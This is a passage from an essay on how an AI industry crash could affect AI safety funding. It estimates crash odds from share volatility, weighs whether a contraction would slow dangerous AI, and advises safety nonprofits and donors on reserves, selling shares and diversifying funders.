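If the field gained experienced researchers and lost newcomers, its work might improve, at least for a while, because experienced researchers are scarcer. This would be hard on the newcomers, and if students saw what had happened to them, fewer would enter the field in later years. Theorists who need little more than a salary would be the cheapest to keep, so a funder with a small budget might find agent foundations and similar subjects more attractive than it does today. That would partly reverse the boom's effect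 on the choice of topics. This is speculative, because the funder might instead protect the large organisations it had spent years building.

### How likely is a crash?

The only published estimate aimed at safety funders is informal. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers were to suffer a drastic drop in valuation or revenue, "say, 80%", within two years. Chen wrote the question for an October meeting and collected comments from about five people. One, who described themselves as generally optimistic about the AI companies, thought the chance was not that low and would have guessed higher than the 10% they said Claude had given. Another thought AI systems had become better forecasters than people and that somebody should ask them for the odds.

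One answer from a model, with no reasoning attached, deserves little weight, particularly as Anthropic makes the model. A rough calculation can at least show what the figure implies. Traders often describe a share by its volatility, σ, the typical size of its movements over a year. If a price moves at random with constant volatility and no expected gain, the chance that it stands at least 80% lower after two years is

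Φ((ln 0.2 + σ²) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. A volatility of 50% gives a chance of about 3%, 65% gives about 10%, and 80% gives about 20%. A volatility of 65% means moves of about 4% on a typical day. Tesla's shares have often been about that jumpy, and Anthropic's fell 8.5% on their second day. So 10% is a reasonable guess for one newly listed company.

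The calculation understates the chance that a single company falls 80%, because real markets collapse suddenly more often than the formula allows and a price can fall that far and recover before the two years end. But Chen asked about several companies at once, and they are less likely to fall 80% together than one of them is alone, so in that respect the calculation overstates the risk.

The question also combines valuation and revenue, which can move in opposite directions. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001, but its sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.9 billion in 2002. A donor who had pledged Amazon shares would have had much less to give, even though the company's sales were growing.

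Anthropic's accounts contain evidence both for and against a bubble. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, whereas many dot-com companies had hardly any customers. In the third quarter its revenue was $16.8 billion, and its adjusted operating margin, which is profit from ordinary business as a share of revenue, leaving out some costs, was 11%. But Mowshowitz calculates that third-quarter revenue was only 45% higher than in the second quarter. Together the figures imply that revenue had grown by nearly 150% the quarter before.

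At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so its $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times its annual revenue and about 200 times its adjusted operating profit. If investors would pay 25 times adjusted operating profit for a mature company, Anthropic would need $60 billion of profit a year to justify that valuation, for example from $200 billion of revenue at a 30% margin. Revenue would reach $200 billion a year in about nine months if it kept growing 45% a quarter, or in almost three years at 10% a quarter. Neither path looks absurd, but investors are already counting on one of them and on margins almost tripling.

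Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter and attributes the slowdown partly to a weak run of models and a strong rival from OpenAI. That explanation is good news for AI in general but less so for Anthropic, because customers who can switch so easily may also force prices down.

Sceptics quoted by Pollard point to high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose by roughly 6% after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Investors who react so strongly to news about one person are nervous. However, Anthropic's shares fell 1.4% that day, so AI companies' prices don't always move together. The evidence supports planning for a crash, which has perhaps a 5% to 20% chance of happening over two years, but not expecting one.

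### Would a crash make AI safer?

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a crash. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, has argued that it could be the best chance to restrict the technology. Companies would have less money for lobbying, and politicians would have less reason to fear that rules would damage a booming industry. Engineers who lost their jobs could work on safety or on something else. Developers would order fewer chips and train fewer very large models, which would give safety researchers more time.

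Many people already want AI development to slow down. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that a statement the Center organised criticising Anthropic's risk-taking had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, within a week of the listing. Moskovitz told the *Times* that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing." A contraction might slow them down, but it could also take away money that would have paid for safety research.

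How much time a fall in investment gave safety researchers would depend on its cause. If investors left because models had stopped improving, the danger from much more capable systems would recede, and safety groups could work more slowly with less money. One of Chen's commenters similarly suggested that the loss might not matter much because funding would be worth far less in that world. But investors might also leave because competition had destroyed profits while the models kept getting better. Chen also suggested that a government might shut Anthropic down in favour of another company's system. In both cases, safety researchers would lose their funding while the danger remained.

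TNW's account of evaluators focuses on this second kind of crash and argues that budgets for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing grew stronger. The concern is reasonable for groups such as Redwood Research, which Berger said would clearly not exist without philanthropy. If money were short, developers would have more reason to rush out models and less patience for hosting evaluators for six days. Evaluators would have more reason to accept developers' terms or take paid work from them.

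A crash would also leave equipment behind. After the dot-com crash, telecommunications companies went bankrupt, but their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and later internet companies used them cheaply. Data centres stay useful for less time than cables because their chips become outdated within a few years. Until then, whoever bought them from bankrupt owners could train large models at a discount. Some buyers might be universities studying safety, but developers with no safety team would probably outbid them.

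Past crashes give some support to the hope for regulation. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, and the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Both laws dealt mainly with how investors, savers and taxpayers had lost money. After an AI crash, legislators would probably start with the debts that financed data centres and what executives had told shareholders. A rule requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would need its own supporters, and some of the money for such advocacy also comes from AI companies. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

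Other countries might also take the lead in AI. American developers depend on private investors, while a government that regards AI as a strategic priority can keep spending through a slump, as South Korea's did in the late 1980s. If the leading laboratories were in a country where outside evaluators had no access, today's safety groups would lose influence even if they kept their budgets. But when a commenter asked whether a crash would also mean that Chinese developers had stalled, Chen thought it probably would. That is plausible if a technical limit caused the crash, since the limit would apply everywhere, but much less plausible if American investors had only lost confidence.

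Even people who want AI to slow down probably shouldn't hope for a crash. It would help only if it had the right cause and politicians used it well, while non-profits and young researchers would suffer in almost any case. But if investment fell because AI progress had really stopped, the danger would probably shrink by more than the field's ability to deal with it. Safety researchers should be willing to say so, even though many of them would lose their jobs.

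### What groups and donors can do now

If a non-profit with a year's spending in reserve lost 80% of its income, the reserve would last 15 months with no cuts, or 40 months if it halved its spending immediately. Forty months is long enough to outlast a fall like Meta's in 2022, and in a longer one it would give staff time to finish projects and find other work. It would not have been long enough after the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq index took 15 years to return to its peak.

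Building the reserve over four years would mean setting aside three months' spending each year. Donors who expect dangerous AI within three years would see that as withholding money when it could do the most good. They should at least not criticise their grantees for saving, since a group with no reserve has to start laying off staff as soon as the first grant payment fails to arrive. The reserve also has to be in cash or government bonds. A charity that keeps donated Anthropic shares because they have been rising has no protection against a contraction.

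Donors can protect themselves by selling AI shares as soon as the rules allow and investing the money elsewhere, though the benefit may be small. Suppose the good a donor does grows with the square root of the money spent, and that shares have a 10% chance of falling 80% and otherwise rise just enough that their expected value equals today's price. A donor who sells now does about 1.6% more good on average than one who holds. With a 30% chance of a crash, selling does 5.8% more good. At a 10% chance, holding is just as good if the donor thinks the shares will gain 3.4% more than the market expects. Anthropic's employees are likely to think they know something the market doesn't, so many will hold.

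This model leaves out the damage from sudden dismissals. A group that shrinks by 80% and later grows back does not recover the researchers who left or the work they abandoned, so the gain from selling early is larger than the model estimates. Donors who have promised budgets to particular organisations have the best reason to sell. They could sell enough to cover three years of those promises and, if they are confident in the company, keep the rest in shares.

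Delay adds to the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that with so few grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to spend. While a donor waits for a good project, their donor-advised fund may still hold Anthropic shares. Most such funds can sell donated shares and reinvest the money, so the donor can diversify as soon as sales are permitted, even before choosing a charity.

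Having several donors helps only if they are unlikely to lose money at the same time. If two donors each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the chances are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If both hold mostly AI shares, both fail close to 10% of the time. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that people in effective altruism had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, a lesson from FTX. A safety group with grants from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's employees and Tallinn would have three funders but would be much less diversified than that suggests, because the wealth of all three is tied to AI.

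Multi-year grants move the risk of a fall in funding from the grantee to the donor, provided the donor has already set the money aside. The Future Fund's promises were worth little once FTX failed. A grant that pays three years' money at the start is much safer for the grantee than one paid yearly from the donor's future share sales. However, a three-year grant also commits the donor to a topic in a field where a popular method can come to look doubtful in half that time. Donors could reduce this problem by funding an organisation and letting its researchers change direction.

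Of the precautions against a fall in AI investment, public funding depends least on AI share prices but takes the longest to arrange. A government that wants evaluators to survive a contraction should fix their budget for several years while voters still see AI as a priority. A levy on AI companies' revenue would be a poor source of funding because it would shrink with the industry. Governments can also change their priorities, as bias researchers found in 2025 when Britain and the United States did so at their institutes. A field that relied entirely on public funding would therefore be vulnerable to changes of government. Safety groups would do better to have both public and private money, and to raise the public money first, because it takes years to arrange and private money is easy to find during the boom.
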